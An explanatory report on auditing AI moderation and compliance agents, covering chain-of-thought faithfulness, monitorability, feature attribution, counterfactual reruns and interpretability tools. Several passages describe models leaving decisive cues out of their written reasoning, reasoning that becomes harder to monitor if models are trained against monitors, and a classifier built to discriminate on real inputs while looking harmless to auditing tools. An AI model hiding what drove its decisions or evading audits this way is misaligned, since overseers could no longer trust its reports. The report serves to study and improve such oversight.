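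These tests all use planted cues, so they may measure an artificial problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted cues. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. Fifteen models answered each question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question.

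In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often left out the hemispheres and wrongly answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the inconsistency.

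GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of inconsistency, at 13.49% of question pairs, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The method detects only one kind of inconsistency, so Claude's reasoning may also have been unfaithful in some of the other 99.96% of pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues also concede that the wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, which would look similar to unfaithful reasoning. A firm could run a simple version of this test by asking its agent whether an advertisement complies with the rule and, in a separate run, whether it breaks the rule. If the agent answers yes to both, it has given at least one bad reason.

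### When the model needs its written reasoning

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* plausibly explains how these omissions arise. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, and information it never mentions can bias each of them. In Case A, the office's name might make the agent read a doubtful phrase more harshly and look less hard for a risk warning. Each step would be defensible, so an examiner checking the text for faulty logic would find none.

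But the same account implies that a model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing it down, even though it can easily leave a small influence unmentioned. Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025 on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs Remain Monitorable*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. A simple cue stated the answer, while a complex one required the model to solve a small problem to find it, for example that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the answer is C.

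All 11 models chose the answer suggested by a simple cue, without mentioning the cue, more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, the largest excess was 5 points, and models that followed the cue usually wrote out the calculation. Dhoot points out that the models may have ignored the complex cues because they couldn't solve them or were less inclined to use them, so the result does not rule out hidden influence on hard tasks. Which tasks are hard also varies between models. Most needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not.

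For Case A, this suggests that the chain of thought is better evidence about some steps than about others. If an advertisement claims both an average return of 7.2% a year and a total gain of 41.6% over five years, the agent may need to write out the compounding to check that the figures agree, and an auditor can follow the arithmetic. But the agent can react to the word "Tampa" without writing out any steps. The same is true of nearly all the influences that a compliance auditor worries about most, such as an office, a username or an old strike.

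Some researchers think the standard test is too strict. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that it confuses an incomplete account with a false one, since no short text could report everything that happens inside a model. They found that, in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed this test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned cues far more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning, up to 90% of the time in some settings. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as a report. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) concludes from experiments that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice.

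The distinction between incomplete and false reasoning is sound, but it helps an auditor less than a developer. If the agent's reasoning about "guaranteed" is accurate but leaves out Tampa, an auditor looking for Tampa will still miss it.

Monitorability, the property METR has in mind, is how well an overseer can detect a particular kind of behaviour by reading the chain of thought. The same text can be monitorable for one purpose and useless for another. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that because today's models reason in ordinary language,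 people can read that reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. Developers could lose this ability if they changed what training rewards or built models that reason in numbers instead of words.

The optimistic results on detecting an intent to misbehave carry over only partly to explaining content decisions, such as why an advertisement was blocked. A plan to deceive somebody over many steps probably has to appear somewhere in the text, but a bias towards one office needs no plan, so it may not appear there. Reasoning may also be getting harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor and that auditors would need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

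### What hidden reasoning means for a deployer

A deployer that uses a recent closed model will usually get only a summary of the model's reasoning. According to the Redwood replication, this is true of the newest Claude models and of all the GPT and Gemini models tested. The replication found that the GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect cues relatively often and that their summaries rarely mentioned those cues. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether the cues were also missing from the full reasoning.

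The firm in Case A has the same problem. If its log contains a summary that doesn't mention Tampa, the omission could have occurred in the model's reasoning or in the vendor's summary of it, and the firm can't check either one. It should at least label the field as a summary, so that an examiner a year later doesn't mistake it for the reasoning. It can still run the Denver and Tampa test but can't calculate a faithfulness rate.

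A deployer with the full chain of thought still has to decide whether to rely on it or on the final answer, which reasoning models write separately and which can differ from it. Young searched both parts for keywords connected with the cue. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Keyword searches are crude, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 such cases. The cue appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining third or so.

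Suppose the agent in Case B writes in its chain of thought that the pharmacist already has a strike for selling medicines and that this settles the matter, but gives "offer to sell a prescription medicine" as its final answer. If the platform copies that answer into the statement of reasons it sends, the notice will omit a fact that the agent apparently relied on, and the platform's own log will contradict the notice. A simple check is to compare the log with the notice before sending it, but a platform that has only summaries of the chain of thought cannot do this properly.

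### Moderation models that read a policy

Older moderation models learned fixed categories of harm during training. Newer ones read the platform's written policy each time they judge a post, so the platform can change a rule without retraining the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models of this type, published in October 2025, which provide their full chain of thought. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that developers can review this chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

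The experiments on exam questions are a reason to qualify that claim. Young tested gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI built the larger safeguard model, and found that 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers mentioned the cue. Further training may have changed this behavior, but a platform that uses the safeguard model should therefore keep the chain of thought as well as the label and the short reason. OpenAI's full technical report also has a section on hallucinated chains of thought.

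In moderation, the cues that could influence a verdict are often part of the normal input. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the model the post and the account's username, biography, stated country, follower count and recent content. The model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. Some of this context is useful. For example, a pharmacist's biography helps the model interpret a post about a medicine. But if the country changed the verdict under a rule that doesn't mention countries, the reasoning might discuss only the post.

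When an agent says that a post breaks clause 4.2 of a written policy, auditors can test whether that clause affected its decision. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar test, which took conversations that broke a rule in a supplied policy and deleted only that rule. The remaining policy allowed the conversations, so a model that followed it should have changed its verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

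The specialised model often gave the same verdict whether or not the rule was included. Li and colleagues attribute this to general ideas of harm that a model learns in training and to the position of rules in the list. The second explanation has separate support, because reordering the rules alone cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.65% to about 74%. A platform that used such a model would partly be enforcing the model developer's notion of harm while citing its own rules.

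This test doesn't directly compare the stated reason with the cause, because Li and colleagues deleted the rule that the dataset's labels identified as broken, which is not always the rule that the model would have cited. To make that comparison, a platform would have to delete the clause that the agent cited and rerun the same post. If the agent then leaves the pharmacist's post up, clause 4.2 mattered. If it still removes the post and cites another clause, the policy may cover the post twice. If it still removes the post and no remaining clause fits, the removal did not depend on the cited clause.

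In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) studied which rules models cite to justify their moderation decisions. They gave models 177 rules they had assembled for Bluesky, a social network, and asked for a short justification with supporting excerpts from the policy. The two models they analysed most closely each left about half of the rules uncited, and about 40% of the rules were cited by neither. The two models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a label, but their citations diverged when they disagreed. For example, one model labelled a crude post about Christ as intolerance and focused on the attack on Christians, while the other labelled it rude and focused on the language.

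This pattern would be expected whether the rules led the models to their verdicts or the models reached a verdict first and then selected a matching rule. Majumdar and colleagues did not delete any cited rules, so their results cannot distinguish between the two. When the models disagreed, two of the researchers judged which had cited the better support, but their agreement with each other was only fair. More than one clause can reasonably justify the same removal, which makes it easy to cite a good one after reaching a verdict.

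Other studies changed the wording of a rule. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a Claude model judged an AI agent collecting prices from a competitor's website. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" in the policy changed the model's verdict from unsafe to safe. In a case from *Jev-Guard* (2026), researchers cut the time a company could keep certain data from 90 days to 30. The model's safety label changed correctly, but its policy label still described 90 days as compliant. These are single cases about agents' actions rather than posts, and they do not show how common such failures are. They do show why a firm should rerun a set of old advertisements after it rewords its manual, even if the lawyers consider the meaning unchanged.

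Reasoning and verdict can also contradict each other openly. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe moderation models that identify a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe, or find nothing wrong and label it unsafe. They trained a model to do this less often. That is useful to an auditor, but reasoning that matches the verdict may still not reveal what caused it. An agent could react to "Tampa" and then justify its verdict with a careful argument about "guaranteed".

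Some developers are removing the written reasoning, mainly because it is slow. Li and colleagues' own model compresses its reasoning into as few as ten internal steps that are not words, then returns only a verdict and the number of the broken rule. It runs about 11 times faster than a comparable model that reasons in text. They argue that the rule number preserves auditability. The number gives an author something to dispute, but an auditor would have no reasoning to check against it.

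### Using a logged chain of thought in an audit

The chain of thought is most useful when it mentions something that shouldn't affect the decision. If an agent writes that it is blocking an advertisement partly because the Tampa office has caused trouble before, the firm has a strong reason to test whether the office's name changes the verdict. The mention alone doesn't prove that it did, since models sometimes mention a fact without using it, but searching every log for office names takes almost no effort.

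An auditor can also check the chain of thought against the rest of the record. In it, the agent may cite section 4.1 when it retrieved section 3, quote a return figure that the fund database never supplied, or argue for approval just before a decision to block. These faults are worth fixing, and the auditor can find them without assuming that the chain of thought is faithful.

The absence of a mention is much weaker evidence. In the invented test, the agent blocked 120 advertisements submitted under Tampa's name, and the name was decisive in 40 of them, or 33%. The agent cited the office in only 10 of those 40. Of the 110 blocks where it did not cite the office, the name was decisive in 30, or 27%. Finding no mention of the office in a log therefore lowers the chance that the name was decisive only from 33% to 27%. With a faithfulness rate of 90%, the agent would have cited the office in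 36 of the 40 cases, and the chance would fall to 4 in 84, or about 5%. But the firm can calculate either figure only after running the test, when it already knows that the name affects verdicts.

For the same reason, a firm can't use a clean chain of thought to prove to FINRA that its agent applied Rule 2210, and a platform can't use one to prove that its notice gave the facts it relied on. A chain of thought can support such a claim if the deployer has also tested the agent on similar content, using the same model version and the cues the agent is likely to encounter.

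Deployers can also make this evidence less reliable by trying to improve it. Dhoot found that models often reasoned openly even when they could have used a cue silently, but warned that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against the monitors that read their reasoning. A firm could do something similar on a small scale by instructing its agent not to mention office names in the logs. The logs would look better, but the names might still affect verdicts.

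## Testing from outside what moved a decision

Swapping the office's name and rerunning the agent is one way to test what influenced a decision. The firm in Case A can run the same test by changing the advertisement's wording, the manual passage the agent retrieved or the agent's instructions, even if it rents the model and can't see inside it.

Such tests can support two kinds of explanation. An attribution divides the credit for a decision among parts of the input or steps of the run, for example by assigning 60% to the word "guaranteed". A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as deleting that word. The two can imply different actions, even for a short advertisement.

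### Dividing the credit for a block

Suppose the agent gives each advertisement a block score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. The advertisement in Case A has a return figure, no risk warning and the word "guaranteed". The firm makes seven other versions to cover every combination of these three features, and the agent scores all eight. The scores in this example are invented.

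| Features present | Block score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Return figure | 0.10 |
| Missing warning | 0.15 |
| "Guaranteed" | 0.45 |
| Return figure and missing warning | 0.30 |
| Return figure and "guaranteed" | 0.55 |
| Missing warning and "guaranteed" | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.90 |

How much a feature adds depends on what else is in the advertisement. Leaving out the warning adds 0.10 to an otherwise clean advertisement, but 0.35 to one that already has a return figure and "guaranteed". The Shapley value accounts for this by introducing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players.

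| Order | Return figure adds | Missing warning adds | "Guaranteed" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, warning, word | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Figure, word, warning | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Warning, figure, word | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Warning, word, figure | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Word, figure, warning | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Word, warning, figure | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.108** | **0.233** | **0.508** |

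The general formula for a feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. For "guaranteed", the formula gives (1/3 × 0.40) + (1/6 × 0.45) + (1/6 × 0.60) + (1/3 × 0.60) = 0.508.

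The three values add up to 0.85, exactly the difference between the full advertisement's score and the clean one's. Features that contribute equally get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the score gets none. But the number of versions to score doubles with every feature, so twenty features need more than a million versions. SHAP, a popular tool from 2017, therefore estimates the values rather than calculating them exactly.

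### Why credit does not give the remedy

The marketing writer wants to know what to change. Deleting "guaranteed" lowers the score to 0.30, and the agent passes the advertisement. Adding a risk warning lowers it only to 0.55, so the agent still blocks it, although the missing warning has a sizeable share of the credit.

She can't find the remedy by subtracting Shapley values either. If she added the warning and deleted the return figure, subtraction would predict a score of about 0.56 and another block. The actual score is 0.45, so the agent would pass the advertisement. Subtraction fails because the values average over versions that are very different from hers. The agent would pass the revised advertisement even though it would still contain "guaranteed" and would probably still break Rule 2210.

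Decisions with identical Shapley values can need different corrections. Suppose one agent blocks an advertisement only if it both contains "guaranteed" and comes from the Tampa office, while a stricter agent blocks it if either is true. Both agents' decisions are scored as 1 for a block and 0 for a pass. When Tampa sends an advertisement containing the word, the word and the office each get a Shapley value of 0.5 under both agents. Changing either one would get the advertisement past the first agent, but the writer would have to change both to get it past the stricter one.

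### When attribution methods mislead

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, describes how a model behaves near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words, and runs the model on each copy to get a score. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

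Suppose LIME used only the advertisement in Case A and the three copies that differ from it in one feature. A formula fitted to these four scores assigns 0.60 to "guaranteed", 0.35 to the missing warning and 0.15 to the return figure. For the version with a warning and no return figure, it predicts 0.40, which is close to the actual score of 0.45 and on the correct side of the threshold. For the version with none of the three features, it predicts an impossible score of −0.20.

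LIME and the Shapley values rank the features in the same order here, but in practice such methods often give different answers about which features mattered. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered this problem in their daily work. When methods conflict, practitioners have little evidence for trusting one over another, according to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). That paper proposes training models so that the methods agree more, though two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

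Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more serious result about methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions. The values must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and each feature's value must depend on that feature alone when features do not interact. For any value such a method could give a feature, there are models that share this value but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the feature. Someone who sees only the value may therefore predict the effect of a change no better than by guessing. Even a value of zero does not show that the feature is irrelevant.

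The theorem assumes a flexible model, such as a neural network, and features that can take more than a few values, so it does not strictly cover features that are either present or absent. The lenient and strict agents show a similar problem for those features. The theorem also describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of tables and images. They checked whether the methods could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if small changes to it mattered at all. SHAP was close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but not on images. None of the datasets consisted of text.

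They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times, as the firm does when it swaps office names. An attribution can still help in choosing which features to test first.

Attributions may also change when the firm replaces its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. In the 1,000 old advertisements, for example, "guaranteed" appeared only in those from Tampa, so one accurate model might rely on the word and another on the office. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each model, while a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the word and the office unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. A firm can ignore the stability requirement while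 it keeps one model version, but it should not assume that the old ranking applies to a new model.

Someone can also design a model to defeat these methods. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever the input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs, so their explanations could describe the harmless rule. The same trick could defeat a simple test in which the firm swaps office names. The firm's test advertisements should therefore look like real ones and reach the agent through the usual channel.

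### Counterfactual explanations and their critics

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued for telling people what would have changed a decision. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. This helps her understand the decision, contest it if the figure is wrong, and decide what to change before applying again. The bank does not have to explain how its model works or disclose much about it.

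They wanted organisations to give such explanations for all automated decisions, including favourable ones. At the time they believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since found that it does. The court also suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, which is close to what they proposed.

A counterfactual explanation should describe a small change, so it needs a measure of size. Wachter and colleagues suggested the following distance between the original data x and the altered data x′:

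d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of item k from its median across the dataset. Changes to an item therefore count for less when it varies widely between people. The formula also favours changing a few items over changing many slightly, which makes the explanation shorter.

They tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made it average. An ordinary squared distance gave an exam score of 45.9 instead of 48 and an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Their own formula gave an exam score of 32.4 and left the earlier grades unchanged.

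For the two black students in the example, the changes that would have altered the outcome included being white. A counterfactual explanation can therefore reveal a cause that the organisation did not know about or would rather not mention. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on models that detect hate speech. Changing the speaker's linguistic identity reversed some verdicts, more often for some ethnicities than for others, although larger models were more robust.

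Critics object that telling people which change to their data would alter a decision is not yet useful advice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued in 2020 that counterfactual explanations assume that people can change one thing without affecting others, and that the model will stay the same until they have done so. They also warned that the organisation chooses which of many possible changes to disclose. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended giving several different counterfactuals. They defended treating each item of data as independent because accurate causal models are hard to build and people can check their data for mistakes without them.

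The objection about acting on the advice is weaker for content than for loans, since the writer can edit her advertisement in a minute. But the firm's choice of explanation matters a great deal, because it could truthfully tell her either to delete "guaranteed" or to add a warning and delete the return figure, and only one of these is likely to make the advertisement compliant. A person should check the suggested version against the rule before the firm sends it to her.

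Measuring the size of a change is also harder for text. Adding "not" before "guaranteed" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not change the meaning at all. Explanations can also help people who break a platform's rules. If the pharmacist learns that her post would have stayed up without "back in stock", a real illegal seller can learn this too, and will drop the phrase and carry on selling.

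### Rerunning an agent with one thing changed

An agent's verdict also depends on what it retrieves and what its tools return. To test these, the firm restores a run from its log up to a chosen step, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. A survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), writes the effect of an event e in a run τ as:

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

U measures the outcome, which for the firm could be whether the agent blocks the advertisement. Because an agent may give different verdicts on the same advertisement, the firm has to run each version many times and compare block rates. In this invented example, the firm runs the agent 200 times per version.

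| Version | Blocks in 200 runs | Change in block rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 184 (92%) | | |
| Section 4.1 of the manual removed | 176 (88%) | −4 points | ±6 points |
| Fund database returns a different figure | 190 (95%) | +3 points | ±5 points |
| "Block if in doubt" becomes "escalate if in doubt" | 60 (30%) | −62 points | ±7 points |

The margin of error is 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/200 + q(1 − q)/200], where p and q are the two block rates. The agent cites section 4.1, but removing that section has no detectable effect in 200 runs of each version. A difference of 4 points would exceed the margin only with about 430 runs of each. The firm's instruction has a far larger effect. The block could still be correct, and the model may have learned the rule in training and not need the manual. But if the firm wants fewer wrongful blocks, it should edit the instruction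 before editing section 4.1.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted one document at a time from the ten search results an agent saw, then replayed the run from that step. How useful a document looked on its own did not predict how much it affected a search with several steps, so an auditor who only reads the retrieved documents could easily miss which ones mattered. The paper attributes every later difference to the deleted document, which is justified only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its run exactly.

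*AgentSHAP* (2025) extends Shapley values to an agent's tools by rerunning the agent with different sets of tools and measuring how similar each new response is to the original. A compliance team should compare the verdicts instead, because two reports on an advertisement can be nearly identical even when one ends in "block" and the other in "pass".

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the step that settled an outcome by rerunning the agent from each step, keeping everything before that step unchanged. The agent that wrongly blocked "returns are not guaranteed" did so because it had retrieved last year's manual at step 2. Suppose it blocks the advertisement in 40% of reruns from step 1 or step 2, and in nearly all reruns from step 3 or step 4. Rerunning from step 1 helps only because the agent also redoes step 2. Shah therefore selects the latest step from which rerunning still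 clearly changes the outcome, which here is step 2, the step the firm needs to fix.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame when two steps cause a failure together. In an artificial test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the method correctly gave those steps similar scores, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant step about 0. All the tests with known answers used artificial processes like this one, so they show that the calculation works but not how well it works on real agents.

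The demonstrations also used simulated tools. A platform needs these too, because an agent that reruns Case B with live tools might give the pharmacist another strike. But a rerun may take actions that the original run didn't, and the simulated tools have to handle them. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen at its first step and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent's action was the same in the old and new runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm can still compare the final verdicts of such runs, but it can't match their later steps to see how the change affected the verdict.

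### Removing evidence in money-laundering checks

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built counterfactual checks into a regulated workflow. Banks' monitoring systems produce large numbers of alerts about possible money laundering, many of them false, and analysts have to dismiss, monitor or escalate each one. In the proposed system, a search tool collects evidence about the customer, the transactions, the bank's policy and similar past cases. Each item gets an identifier. A language model then recommends an action, citing the items for and against it. A program rejects the recommendation if it cites an item that does not exist or gives figures that don't match the evidence.

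The system then runs counterfactual checks. It changes a fact the model gave as a reason, or removes an item the model cited, and runs the model again to see whether the recommendation and citations change accordingly. Torres and colleagues compared this system with simpler versions, mainly on synthetic data. Their main dataset contains 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated from a statistical model of a bank's confidential records.

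| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Citations of items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited items support | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate response to the removal of a cited item | 39% | 57% | 76% |

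Simple threshold rules caught slightly more of the suspicious alerts (78%), but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious. Most of the language model's improvement came from the retrieved evidence. The counterfactual checks affected the removal test results most, which is unsurprising because that test resembles the checks.

The 76% is the share of cases in which the model stopped citing the removed item and adjusted its rationale or its decision. The model could sometimes pass by rewriting the explanation and recommending the same action, so the figure doesn't measure how often the cited evidence caused the recommendation. A separate rules engine or scoring model also determines whether a change to the facts should alter the outcome. If that engine or model is wrong, the check will favour explanations that share its mistake.

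The paper gives too little detail for much confidence in the exact numbers. Torres and colleagues do not name the language models or give margins of error, and they refer to a test protocol in Section 4.7, which is missing from the paper. They also describe a test of whether decisions stay the same after harmless changes, such as reordering equivalent transactions, but report no result for it.

The design is still a good model for content workflows. The firm in Case A could number the passages in its manual, reject citations of passages that don't exist, and rerun the agent without the passage it cited. It could also test stability by renaming the file or reordering paragraphs that don't depend on each other. If either change alters the verdict, the agent is responding to something that shouldn't matter.

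The results are less likely to carry over to advertisements. Much of the evidence about an alert consists of amounts, dates and account links, which a program can check and change one at a time. But whether an advertisement is promissory depends on its wording as a whole, and removing a phrase can change the meaning of the sentences around it. The extra runs also take time and money. Torres and colleagues suggest saving the full procedure for high-risk or ambiguous alerts, which would suit a platform too.

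### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rerunning one model can't show whether another equally accurate model would have decided the case differently. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They trained the same model 40 times to detect toxic posts, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the best publicly available model.

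At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the test posts. With another model and training set, 16 equally good versions disagreed on 23.9%. Disagreement was more common on posts that divided human annotators, but it also occurred on posts that the annotators had unanimously judged toxic or harmless. In the first experiment, the versions disagreed more often on posts attacking LGBTQ people (about 35%) than on posts attacking women or men (about 30%).

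Gomez and colleagues overstate this when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, because adding versions can only increase the share of posts on which at least two disagree. Any two of the 35 versions disagreed on 8.3% of posts on average, which is a better estimate of how many verdicts would change if a platform retrained its model once. On a typical disputed post, about 86% of the versions gave one verdict and 14% the other. The researchers also chose datasets that are hard for automated systems and tested small classifiers that are now several years old.

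Later work has compared newer systems, though not equally accurate copies of one model. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The average hate score ran from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems use different scales, so this gap does not show how often their verdicts conflict, but it suggests that a platform's choice of vendor affects which posts stay up. In Majumdar and colleagues' study of Bluesky, two recent models agreed fairly well. Their agreement on moderated posts, corrected for chance, was 0.78 (1 is perfect), and it was higher on other posts.

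In Case B, the agent might have left the pharmacist's post up if it had not included "back in stock". A model trained with another seed might also have left the post up exactly as she wrote it. She cannot learn this by testing the platform's model, but the platform could find out by running her post through several models of similar quality. If their verdicts differ, the platform should give the post to a person, who may find the answer obvious. Running five models costs roughly five times as much as running one, so a platform might reserve this check for decisions that could lead to an account ban.

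## Looking inside the model, and making decisions readable by design

Swapping the office's name tests only an influence that the firm already suspects, and it doesn't show how the name affected the verdict. Mechanistic interpretability aims to find unsuspected influences by studying the numbers a model computes on the way to a verdict, which requires access to the model's internals. Another approach is to replace the single verdict with a series of questions that people can read.

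### Activations, probes and features

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations for "guaranteed" may encode that the word belongs to a claim about returns, but usually no single number represents this.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations instead of text. The firm could collect the activations h from 1,000 old advertisements, label each advertisement as promissory or not, and fit weights w and a constant b that predict the label:

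p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but its success proves only that the activations contain the information it detects. A probe for "submitted by Tampa" would almost certainly succeed whether or not the name affects the verdict, because the name is in the model's input.

Probes also find only what somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Training minimises the following quantity, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in slightly different notation:

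‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a(i)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, a(i) is the strength of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for using features. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders with dictionaries of tens of thousands of features or more, only hundreds of which are active at a time.

A toy example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "promise" is (1, 0), "Tampa" is (0, 1) and "negation" is (−0.6, 0.8). The Denver office submits an advertisement that contains "returns are not guaranteed". The model represents this as 3 units of promise and 3 of negation, which gives the activation (1.2, 2.4). But 1.2 units of promise and 2.4 of Tampa give the same activation. Their strengths add up to 3.6 instead of 6, so their penalty is lower, and the autoencoder would report Tampa in an advertisement from Denver. A mix-up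 this bad is less likely with thousands of numbers, but a perfect reconstruction still doesn't prove that the model uses the features the autoencoder reports.

Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and the name is only a hypothesis. If the firm finds a feature that seems to stand for promissory claims, it should check that "you cannot lose" activates it and "returns are not guaranteed" does not.

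*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for studying models that sort texts into categories, which is close to what a compliance agent does. For each feature, the tool displays example texts, the model's correct and wrong predictions on texts that activate the feature, and how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's strength. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. The example model in the paper sorts news articles by topic, and one of its features responds to sports statistics. A compliance team could use a similar tool to look for features that are common among wrongly blocked advertisements.

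### Tracing one output

Features describe what the model represents, but not which of them led to the output. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to link them, the attribution graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the parts of the model that process each token separately. The replacement does the same work with features.
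2. They run a prompt and add error terms that make up for everything the replacement gets wrong on it.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token of the output.
4. They prune the graph. The default settings remove about 90% of the features and other nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

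The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

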